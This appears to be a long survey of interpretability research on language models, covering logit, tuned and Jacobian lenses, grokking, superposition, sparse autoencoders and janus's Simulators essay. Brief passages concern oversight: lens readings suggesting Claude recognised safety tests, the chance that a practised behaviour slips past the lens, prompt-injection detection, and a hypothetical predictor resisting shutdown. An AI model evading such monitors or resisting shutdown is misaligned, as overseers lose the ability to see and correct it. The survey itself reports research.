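Another example tested how GPT-2 copies a rare word. The text had a sentence about what people sometimes mean when they say "plasma", followed by the start of a second sentence, "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 predicted "plasma", but the word became its top guess only in the last few layers. This surprised nostalgebraist, because the repeated phrase was easy to see in the input. The model must have stored the word in a form the lens could not decode. He had warned that the activations probably held information that a list of likely tokens would not show.

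### What happens to the input

nostalgebraist first concluded that GPT-2 discards its input almost at once. He had expected the early layers to look like the input token and the late ones like the output, with a gradual change in between. But after a single layer, the reading was already closer to the model's final prediction than to the input.

He had measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions p and q over the tokens v:

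KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, but a commenter, Gurkenglas, pointed out that it is not a distance, because the result depends on which distribution comes first. For example, the divergence between a 50–50 guess and a 99–1 guess is 2.33 bits in one order and 0.92 bits in the other. So a big jump relative to the output did not show that the vector had moved equally far from the input.

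Gurkenglas and another commenter, algon33, suggested comparing each layer with the input instead. nostalgebraist did so and added the results to the post. The jump after the first layer was still there but far smaller. Many input tokens stayed in the top few thousand of the 50,257 tokens, and the first "plasma" was especially well preserved. He guessed that early layers keep rare words available for copying. But the early layers had not done this for "G" and "PT", the two tokens that make up "GPT", so he left the question open.

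### Where the logit lens fails

GPT-2 turned out to be an easy case. In May 2021 nostalgebraist published a notebook that tried the lens on other models, including EleutherAI's GPT-Neo, where it gave almost nothing useful. He tried keeping the model's last layer and skipping only the ones before it,

LayerNorm(h + F(h)) W,

where F(h) is what the last layer adds. This helped only partly. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which even this version produced no interpretable guesses before layer 21.

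The lens also did badly on BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and on OPT 125M, one of Meta's smallest models. In more than half of their layers, the lens's top guess was often the input token. nostalgebraist's observation that the readings almost never look like the input was therefore true of GPT-2 but not of transformers in general.

One cause is that a model can represent the same information differently at different layers. Belrose and colleagues measured which entries of the vectors tend to vary together, and found that the pattern changed steadily from layer to layer and often sharply at the last one. The unembedding matrix fits only the last layer's pattern. A few entries also have enormous variance, but only at some layers. In the largest Pythia model, two such entries first appear at layer 4.

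Another cause is that the lens sets all later additions to zero. If the later layers usually add roughly the same vector, the model may have come to depend on it, and leaving it out distorts every reading in the same way. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by averaging the lens's probabilities for each token over a large body of text. An unbiased lens would give the same averages as the model's final output, even if it was often wrong about individual words. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two sets of averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the divergence between the averaged final outputs of a very small Pythia model and the largest one was 0.0068 bits.

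This bias is too large to treat the readings as a record of a model revising its prediction. Anyone who knew the direction of the bias could predict, without looking at the text, how the next readings would move.

### The tuned lens

To solve this problem, Belrose and colleagues translated each layer's vectors before reading them. Six of the eight researchers listed EleutherAI as an affiliation, which makes them a borderline case of independent researchers. In the paper, the team thanks nostalgebraist for discussions that led to it.

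Their tuned lens is

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b).

The matrix A converts the layer's vectors into the form that the last layer uses, and the vector b replaces the missing additions with a constant. Each layer has its own A and b. They start as "change nothing", and training adjusts them to minimise the average of

KL(the model's final probabilities ‖ the lens's probabilities).

The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction, not the true next word, so it gains nothing by learning facts that are missing from the model. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. A full set of lenses took under an hour to train on a machine with eight graphics processors.

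The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens, and its predictions had lower perplexity on every family of models tested. But a trained lens might use patterns in the vectors that the model doesn't use. To check this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions that had the most effect on the lens's output. They replaced the vector's component along each direction with its average value and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of a Pythia model with 410 million weights, directions with a larger effect on the lens also tended to have a larger effect on the model (a rank correlation of 0.89). They found no direction that had a strong effect on the lens but not on the model.

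They also tested whether changing a vector shifted the lens's probabilities and the model's in the same way. They replaced the part of the vector that lay along the lens's ten most important directions with the same part from an unrelated text. The two sets of probabilities moved in more similar directions than they did with the logit lens, although the improvement was modest.

The practical results were less impressive. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to make a model misbehave. They recorded how the probability of each possible answer changed from layer to layer, then used a standard program to flag unusual cases. On five of nine tasks, the detector separated attacked prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, but an existing method that used data from only one middle layer did just as well on those five. That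 method beat the tuned lens on two of the other tasks and lost on one.

Training lenses for very large models takes a lot of computation, because the number of entries in A is the square of the vector's length. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) started with the matrix that leaves the vector unchanged and trained only a small correction to it, built from two narrow matrices. On the smallest GPT-2, this meant training a sixth as many numbers, and the fit was slightly worse. They trained 482 lenses this way for a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They also found that the places where a behaviour was easiest to read were not always the best places to change it.

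### Anthropic's Jacobian lens

A tuned lens learns to predict a model's final answer, which can hide the intermediate steps. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give an example from Claude in which the answer was "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network. Anthropic's new lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also picked up "Mars", but before the 58% point it gave only fragments such as "vah".

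The new method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number coming out of a process changes when each number going in changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues computed it for the part of the model between layer ℓ and the end, and averaged it:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t),

JLens(h) = LogitLens(Jh).

The average covers a thousand 128-token passages, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. Including later positions lets the lens pick up a word that the model may use several tokens later. If J leaves its input unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

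Suppose each vector has two numbers. The unembedding column for "spider" is (0, 1) and the one for "the" is (1, 0), but layer 20 stores the idea of a spider as (1, 0). The logit lens would decode this as "the". If the later layers usually turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), multiplying by J corrects the error by making the same change, and the result decodes as "spider".

Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-lens as a "principled refinement of the logit lens" with the same basic premise. They say it takes the idea of a separate linear map for each layer from the tuned lens, and they trace the averaging of Jacobians to Evan Hernandez and colleagues, who had used it to study how models recall facts. They found the logit lens very useful, and in later layers it showed much of the same content as the J-lens. They thought the tuned lens added nothing to the other two.

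In *Lenses*, a set of university course notes, Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) called nostalgebraist's "anonymous blog post" the first attempt to interpret the workings of a GPT-like model. That is too strong, because nostalgebraist mentions earlier work on transformers' attention in the post. He claimed only that he had not seen his observation made elsewhere.

### Changing a spider into an ant

The J-lens also provides a direction in the residual stream for each token, which researchers can use to change a model's intermediate representations. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers' readings, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the residual stream vector and left the rest of the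 vector unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 questions that each had one unstated step. The top answer changed to match the new step in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. Exchanging the intermediate words worked at an earlier depth than exchanging the answers. This suggests that the model was still using the word to find the answer, and that the exchange didn't work simply by inserting some "6" already contained in the "ant" direction.

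To see whether these directions were special, Gurnee and colleagues also represented each concept without the lens, as the model's average activity on prompts about it. They split each average into a part made from a few J-lens directions and a remainder, and swapped each part separately.

| Test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | J-lens directions | Part made from J-lens directions | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
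| Name an item you have thought of: replacement reaches the top five | 88% | 59% | 5% |
| Answer a two-step question: top answer changes to match | 60% | 61% | 28% |

The first part accounted for only about 6 to 15% of the variation in the averages, but had most of the effect. When the researchers also stopped the remainder from influencing the J-lens directions in later layers, the remainder's figure fell from 28% to 6%. This is much stronger evidence than a list of plausible words, because it shows that the model uses these directions to reach its answer.

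The J-lens doesn't cover everything a model does. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. They describe tasks like continuing the passage as automatic, comparing them to things people do without thinking. The paper's title refers to a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes selected information widely available, but the researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

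Researchers hope the lens can reveal thoughts that a model does not write down. In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the readings, which suggests that Claude had recognised a test. But the lens can identify only ideas that have a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that it could catch every harmful plan, and a well-practised behaviour might bypass the directions the lens reads.

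### What averaging can hide

An average may not resemble any of the things that went into it. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v, the strength of the lens's response is

a(v) × ρ₁(v) × ρ₂(v),

where a is the average size of the direction's effect on the final layer. The other two factors run from 0 to 1. The first measures how steady the effect is from one later token to the next, and the second how similar it is across different texts.

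Suppose a direction has an effect of size 10 in every text, but pushes the output one way in half the texts and the opposite way in the rest. The effects average to zero, so the lens misses the direction. A direction with an effect of size 3 that always pushes the same way keeps its full strength in the average. The lens therefore favours steady information, such as a document's topic, over information that changes with every word. Ostrow and colleagues confirmed on four open models that the directions the lens picked out were more consistent than random ones. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) proposes averaging only the pairs of positions with the strongest effects and treating the rest as noise.

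The text used to fit a lens also affects its readings. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) reports that lenses fitted on English and on Chinese text can give words in different languages for the same vector, so claims that models "think in English" call for caution. Gurnee and colleagues had found the English word "big" in Claude's readings when they asked, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". They also replaced "big" with "long", and Claude answered with the Chinese word for "long". The second result is more convincing because it does not depend on the reading alone.

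### Replications on other models

Anthropic asked several outside researchers, including Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, to comment on its global workspace paper. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, contributed *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). He called it a "fantastic paper" and was persuaded that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, which the J-lens can partly read. He expected the lens to be good for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour but not for confirming them, because it would miss things and produce false positives. He gave no strong opinion on the comparison with consciousness.

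Nanda also noticed that most of the J-lens's measured improvement over the logit lens came from including later tokens. When Anthropic limited the Jacobian to its effect on the current token, the J-lens did only slightly better than the logit lens on the company's tests. The correction for changes between layers may therefore matter less than the theory suggests, although Gurnee and colleagues thought that even the limited version gave better readings in earlier layers.

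Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, using only 25 passages. They reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and misspelled words, and had moderate success in getting the model to maintain an internal representation of a named idea. Their tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, and Nanda thought the cause might be their own mistakes or a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the final answers always worked better than swapping the intermediate words. Nanda blamed this on the questions being too easy, because they used closely related pairs such as France and Paris.

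He considered the core claims replicated, and the results show that the lens is not specific to Claude. But the two-step and arithmetic experiments, which he had found especially convincing in Anthropic's paper, did not work clearly on Qwen. The best evidence that the lens reveals steps of reasoning still comes from Anthropic's tests on its own models.

A self-described beginner with an Intel Mac got a much worse result for the J-lens on GPT-2. The test used 60 prompts and compared how highly each lens ranked the model's final output token. On the smallest GPT-2, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. The logit lens typically placed the token in the top 43, while the J-lens placed it thousands of ranks down in the early layers. On the next size up, with 355 million weights, the J-lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers and practically tied at the other.

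The code seems to have been sound. With J set to change nothing, the J-lens matched the logit lens exactly, and the Jacobians agreed with direct measurements. Using 150 passages instead of 30 made no real difference. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each passage, where GPT-2 has some abnormally large values, improved the J-lens's average rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer. After the experimenter set 99% of J to zero, the J-lens appeared to beat the logit lens at seven layers. But a lens can score well on rankings just by always guessing common tokens, and this one gave only nine different top guesses across all 60 prompts, all of them commas, spaces and other common filler.

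The main comparison tested the J-lens on something it was not designed to do. Gurnee and colleagues had reported that it was the worst of the three lenses at matching Claude's next-token prediction, and considered this a strength because they wanted to see the steps before the answer. The comparison also used GPT-2, on which the logit lens works unusually well. In a second test, the J-lens was also worse at predicting the next five tokens. This result is harder to dismiss because the J-lens formula includes effects on later text.

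These results are good evidence that the J-lens is not a better general-purpose replacement for the logit lens on small GPT-2 models. They don't show whether it finds intermediate steps in larger models, because the experiment did not test for them and a model with 124 million weights can do very little multi-step reasoning in a single pass. The gap widened between the two model sizes, but that is too little evidence to establish a trend. A fairer test would use questions with known intermediate steps on a model that can answer them. This no longer requires a lab's hardware, since the open project *JLence* rebuilds Anthropic's experiments on a single Mac for models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights.

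## Reverse engineering networks and finding features

The logit lens converts a model's intermediate vectors into word predictions, but it does not show how the model arrives at them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the procedure that a network's weights carry out. In 2022 and 2023, researchers inside and outside the labs often worked on the same parts of this problem within months of each other.

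### A network that learned to add

In January 2022 OpenAI researchers reported that small transformers trained on arithmetic would memorise their training examples and fail on all others, then, long afterwards, start getting the others right too. They called this grokking. A year later *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explained in detail how one such network worked.

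Their network did addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. It was a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP, the small network that follows the attention step. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy stayed low until around 10,000 passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100%.

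Nanda found that the network places numbers on a circle, like hours on a clock, and adds them by rotation. At frequency k, the number n becomes the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113. At k = 14, for example, 100 is 0.389 of the way round the circle (ignoring whole turns) and 20 is at 0.478. These add up to 0.867, the position of 7.

The network never handles the angles themselves. It turns each input into a sine and a cosine, then combines them in the attention step and the MLP using two school identities:

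cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last step gives every possible answer c a score,

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 out of 1. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores 1.4.

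### Checking the explanation

It's easy to come up with a plausible explanation of a network, so Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. They first broke the input weights down into waves and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any real strength. The later parts of the network used five of those six.

They then looked for the identities in the MLP's activity. For cos(w(a + b)), the two products should have coefficients equal in size and opposite in sign. At frequency 14 they were 44.6 and −43.6. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores also accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's more than 1.4 million logits across all pairs of inputs.

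In the most convincing tests, the researchers removed parts of the network's computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while removing any other did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the parts their explanation left out were mostly noise. When they removed the ten directions that carry the five sines and five cosines out of the MLP, the network did worse than random guessing.

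*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) later extended the approach to other mathematical operations. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a qualitatively different mechanism for the same task. So Nanda's explanation is very well supported for the networks he and his colleagues examined, but other networks may do the addition differently.

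### Progress before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies mattered, they could go back through training and look for them, using two measures they defined. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its logits keep only the five key frequencies, and it shows how good the general method has become. Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, and it shows how well the network could do from memory alone.

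| Passes through the data | What changed | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fell | The network memorised the training pairs |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while test loss stayed flat | The circular method gradually took over |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss suddenly dropped and the weights shrank sharply | The memorised answers disappeared |

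The network had therefore learned the general method well before its test accuracy jumped, but until the last phase, what it had memorised interfered with its answers on new pairs. Nanda and colleagues attributed the change to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, because the circular method gets the same answers with smaller weights than memorising does. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar penalty. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also attributes the change to weight decay, in a simpler kind of network, but describes it as cleaning up a noisy version of the wave-based solution.

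The measures can't forecast a jump in a new network, because calculating them requires the key frequencies, which the researchers found by studying the finished network. They acknowledged that they had no general way to predict when a jump would come, and that the analysis had taken a lot of manual work on a very simple task.

### Nanda's position and TransformerLens

Nanda, Tom Lieberum and Jess Smith listed themselves on the paper as independent researchers, and Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt were at the University of California, Berkeley. Lieberum had built the minimal version of the task and noticed the repeating patterns, and Nanda did most of the reverse engineering. Nanda is a borderline case because he had previously worked on Anthropic's interpretability team. He co-authored the two Anthropic papers whose techniques the study drew on most heavily. In the acknowledgements he thanked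 the team, especially Chris Olah, for mentorship "without which this investigation would never have happened".

The study shows that someone with this training did not need a lab's computers. The network was tiny, and the researchers published a Colab notebook with the code to replicate their results. Studying a real language model was more awkward because each open model's code was organised differently. A researcher who wanted to read or change a value partway through a model's computation had to work out where to find it each time.

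Nanda wrote TransformerLens, a free Python library, to solve this problem. After leaving Anthropic, he had found the public tools frustrating, and he modelled the library on Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool. It loads GPT-2, Pythia and many other open models into one common format and gives every intermediate value a standard name. A single command runs a prompt and saves all these values. A researcher can also attach a "hook", a short function that changes a chosen value while the model runs. This makes it easy to copy a layer's output from one prompt into another and see whether the answer changes.

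TransformerLens has made small experiments quick. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* describes one that took about 20 hours, in which an applicant to Nanda's mentoring programme used the library to alter individual neurons in Gemma 2, an open model from Google.

### Why one neuron responds to several things

In the addition network, most neurons dealt with a single frequency, which made them fairly easy to understand. Neurons in language models are usually harder to understand. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

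In September 2022 Anthropic researchers proposed an explanation called superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A model may need to represent more concepts, or features, than it has neurons, so it gives each feature a direction that involves many neurons. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three features if they point 120° apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

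Suppose only f₁ is active, with strength 2, so the vector is (2, 0). The dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Setting the negative ones to zero gives the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. But if f₁ and f₂ are both active with strength 2, the dot product for each is only 1. The arrangement therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning few are active at once.

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on–off neuron and four equally common situations, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one of them, the average loss is about 0.8. If it fires in two, the loss is about 0.7, so training favours giving the neuron two meanings. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes, such as features that are at right angles to each other but don't line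 up with individual neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, the task is to recover the feature directions from the model's activity alone. A sparse autoencoder does this with a small extra network. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, the encoder turns a vector x from the language model into a longer list of feature strengths c, and the decoder rebuilds x from them:

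c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc = Σ cᵢfᵢ

Each row of the matrix M is one feature direction fᵢ, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With the three directions above as rows and b at zero, this is the same calculation as in the plane.

Training adjusts M and b to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ |cᵢ|.

The first term penalises bad reconstructions and the second penalises having many active features. The researchers choose α to set the balance between the two. They also fix the length of every fᵢ at 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

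A reader of an early report on the method pointed out that the penalty tends to make the autoencoder underestimate how strongly a feature is active. For example, if the right strength is 2 and α is 1, the loss is (2 − c)² + c, which is lowest when the estimated strength c is 1.5.

### Conjecture's report, December 2022

The early report was Sharkey, Braun and Millidge's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), a forum post from mid-December. The three worked at Conjecture, a London AI safety start-up that Connor Leahy of EleutherAI had co-founded. They are a borderline case of independent researchers, because Conjecture paid them but did not train leading models.

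They began with artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. They drew twice as many random directions as the data had dimensions, and made each data point by adding a few of them together. The autoencoder recovered almost all of the directions, even with up to eight times as many features as it needed. This slightly surprised them, since the autoencoder could have reconstructed the data well using the wrong directions.

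The results on a small six-layer language model were unclear. Autoencoders of different sizes often learned quite different features, whereas on the artificial data they had learned similar ones. The researchers tentatively estimated that the model held more than 100,000 features in vectors of 256 numbers, and warned that extracting the features of a large model might cost more than training it. Sharkey later regretted giving the figure because many readers had taken it too seriously. He also strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not been trained long enough.

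### Two papers in autumn 2023

Cunningham and colleagues published their paper in September 2023, and Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October. A LessWrong post of 5 July had already tentatively reported more than 600 single-meaning features in a small model. Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs worked on the paper through EleutherAI, and grants supported some of the team. Sharkey, by then at the non-profit Apollo Research, supervised the project. CoreWeave supplied the computing, as it had for GPT-NeoX.

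A member of Cunningham's team compared the methods in *Comparing Anthropic's dictionary learning to ours*. "Dictionary" here means the autoencoder's set of features.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia, 6 and 24 layers | Built for the study, 1 layer |
| Weights, excluding those for the vocabulary | 19 million and 300 million | About 200,000 |
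| Where they looked | Mainly the residual stream | The MLP's 512 neurons |
| Vectors used to train the autoencoder | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Encoder and decoder | One shared matrix | Separate matrices |
| Features that never activate | Left alone | Reset during training |

The independent researchers studied much larger models than Anthropic did, but Anthropic trained its autoencoders on at least 160 times as much data and found that more data made the features sharper. The independent researchers could train an autoencoder in under an hour on one graphics processor.

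To measure how understandable their features were, Cunningham and colleagues used a method from OpenAI. GPT-4 read passages where a feature was active and described the feature, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the feature's activity in other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. For the first five features in one layer, the scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. In the early layers, their features scored far better on average than those from older methods, but in the final layer there was almost no difference.

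They also tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. In a sentence where Alice gives Bob a snack, they changed the features to match a version with Vanessa in Bob's place. They could move the model's prediction towards the new version with fewer changes than when they used a standard statistical method. But the features didn't capture everything. When they replaced one layer's vectors in the smaller Pythia model with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40.

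Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had a person score neurons and features on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not suggest what it represented, and the median feature scored 12. They also forced a feature for Arabic script to stay active, and the model produced Arabic text. They made a stronger case than Cunningham and colleagues that individual features were meaningful, but their language model was too small for practical use. Cunningham and colleagues had better evidence that the method worked on an ordinary language model.

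### What each team acknowledged

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge presented their Conjecture report as a response to Anthropic's superposition paper, which had suggested dictionary learning as one of three ways forward. They thanked Trenton Bricken, later the lead author of Anthropic's 2023 paper, for comments. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the Conjecture report had motivated their work. Anthropic cited both groups, described its own method as similar to Sharkey's, and noted that the two had "independently investigated" sparse autoencoders.

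The teams knew of each other's work. *Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models*, a replication from June 2023, reports that Bricken had already reproduced the Conjecture result at Anthropic. Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to Anthropic's paper, had commented on a draft of Cunningham's. The two autumn papers reported separate experiments with a shared starting point, so neither team can claim to have come up with the approach alone. Other researchers had already applied sparse dictionary learning to language models in 2021.

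Of the three, Conjecture has the earliest dated demonstration that this simple autoencoder can undo superposition, though only on artificial data. Sharkey later estimated that the post sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months. That seems reasonable, since Anthropic was already trying several kinds of dictionary learning.

### Doubts about the features

Anthropic soon applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on its residual stream. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, by a member of one of the outside teams, observed that the design was almost identical to the one both groups had used eight months earlier. The writer doubted that the method could find a particular feature on request. He also thought the feature names were misleading, because a feature Anthropic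 had named after the Golden Gate Bridge was usually active on text unrelated to the bridge.

Autoencoders' reconstructions were also still poor. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, used the Chinchilla scaling curves to express the damage in terms of training compute. Replacing the vectors at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstructions typically made a model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a calculation through several layers would need several autoencoders and might make predictions even worse.

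In January 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* reported that autoencoders found features with similar interpretability scores in trained transformers and in transformers with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, but its vectors still depend on the input, so an autoencoder can easily find a feature that responds to a particular word. A high score of the kind Cunningham and colleagues used is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

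Tests that change a model's behaviour are better evidence, but Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that even these tests can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Their title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics appeared to detect social emotions in a dead salmon. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives.

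In March 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that simple classifiers detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did. The team gave the method lower priority.

### Back to individual neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed unreadable, but several groups have since questioned that premise. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explaining a model's behaviour took no more neurons than autoencoder features. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimated that about 90% of neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata had worked on the original evidence for polysemantic neurons, and now thinks that he and others misread it. In one of his examples, a neuron that detected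 the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", a combination that looks arbitrary to anyone who sees only the end result.

Anthropic published its own reassessment on 23 November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel's author. In both cases, the neuron adds "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still have more than one meaning by adding different things on different occasions.

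In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons, which need no extra training, steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Even if each neuron is readable, the explanation of a single prediction may involve too many neurons to follow by hand. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied in a Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. A reply on LessWrong by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number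 needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

Sparse autoencoders remain in use. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* called them a "valuable tool" and described a new version that averages activity over a whole turn of a conversation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer alternative, in which one copy of a language model describes a vector in ordinary English and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description.

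Anthropic's interpretability team has meanwhile moved away from the goal of completely breaking a model down into understandable parts, which first made sparse autoencoders attractive. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now prioritises research that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal.

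## Accounts of how models behave

Interpretability researchers look for explanations inside a network. Other independent researchers worked only from the text that models produced, and tried to describe what kind of thing was producing it. The best-known attempt is janus's essay *Simulators*, published on LessWrong on 2 September 2022, which drew on hundreds of hours with GPT-3. janus was then at Conjecture, the start-up that produced the early report on sparse autoencoders, and so is a borderline case of an independent researcher.

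### The model and its characters

Most writing on AI safety had assumed that a powerful AI would be an agent, a system that acts to achieve a goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had also discussed oracles (which answer questions), genies (which carry out commands) and tools. GPT-3 could behave like any of these when prompted to, but it would just as readily imitate a liar or a fool. janus thought none of these categories described the model itself.

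The essay calls the model a simulator and whatever appears in its text a simulacrum. A simulacrum is often a person, but it can also be a computer's output or a whole courtroom. janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern a student sitting an exam but are not judged by the student's answers. If GPT-3 writes a character who gets a sum wrong, another prompt may produce a character who gets it right.

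The idea had forerunners, which janus cited. In 2020 the philosopher David Chalmers compared GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents. *Social Simulacra*, a 2022 academic paper, described GPT-3 in similar terms.

### The argument from next-token training

janus argued that this behaviour follows from how a base model learns. Suppose a certain opening is followed by token *x* with true probability p(x), and the model assigns it q(x). The model's average loss is

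−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + KL(p‖q).

The first term on the right is uncertainty that no model can remove. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero only when q equals p. Training therefore favours giving each continuation the probability it has in real text, whether or not the continuation is true or helpful. People with incompatible aims and very different abilities wrote that text, so a good predictor has to be able to continue what any of them wrote. A model trained to predict can simulate an agent with any goal, at any level of skill up to the model's own limit. janus called this the prediction orthogonality thesis.

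The argument also relies on the fact that this kind of training never rewards the model for where its own writing ends up. The model predicts a token, the training program corrects it, and the real text continues the same way whatever the model predicted. An agent that wanted to predict well would have a reason to steer towards repetitive text, and perhaps to resist being switched off. janus saw no reason to expect GPT-3 to do either.

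In a footnote, janus conceded that training does not only improve a model's prediction of the next token. Attention lets later positions use calculations made at earlier ones, so training also adjusts those earlier calculations to help predict later tokens. A model can therefore learn to prepare for later tokens, even though training does not reward it for influencing what they are.

### What the account predicts about base models

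A prompt seldom settles who is writing. If *c* stands for a possible writer or character, an ideal predictor would calculate

P(next | text) = Σ P(c | text) × P(next | c, text),

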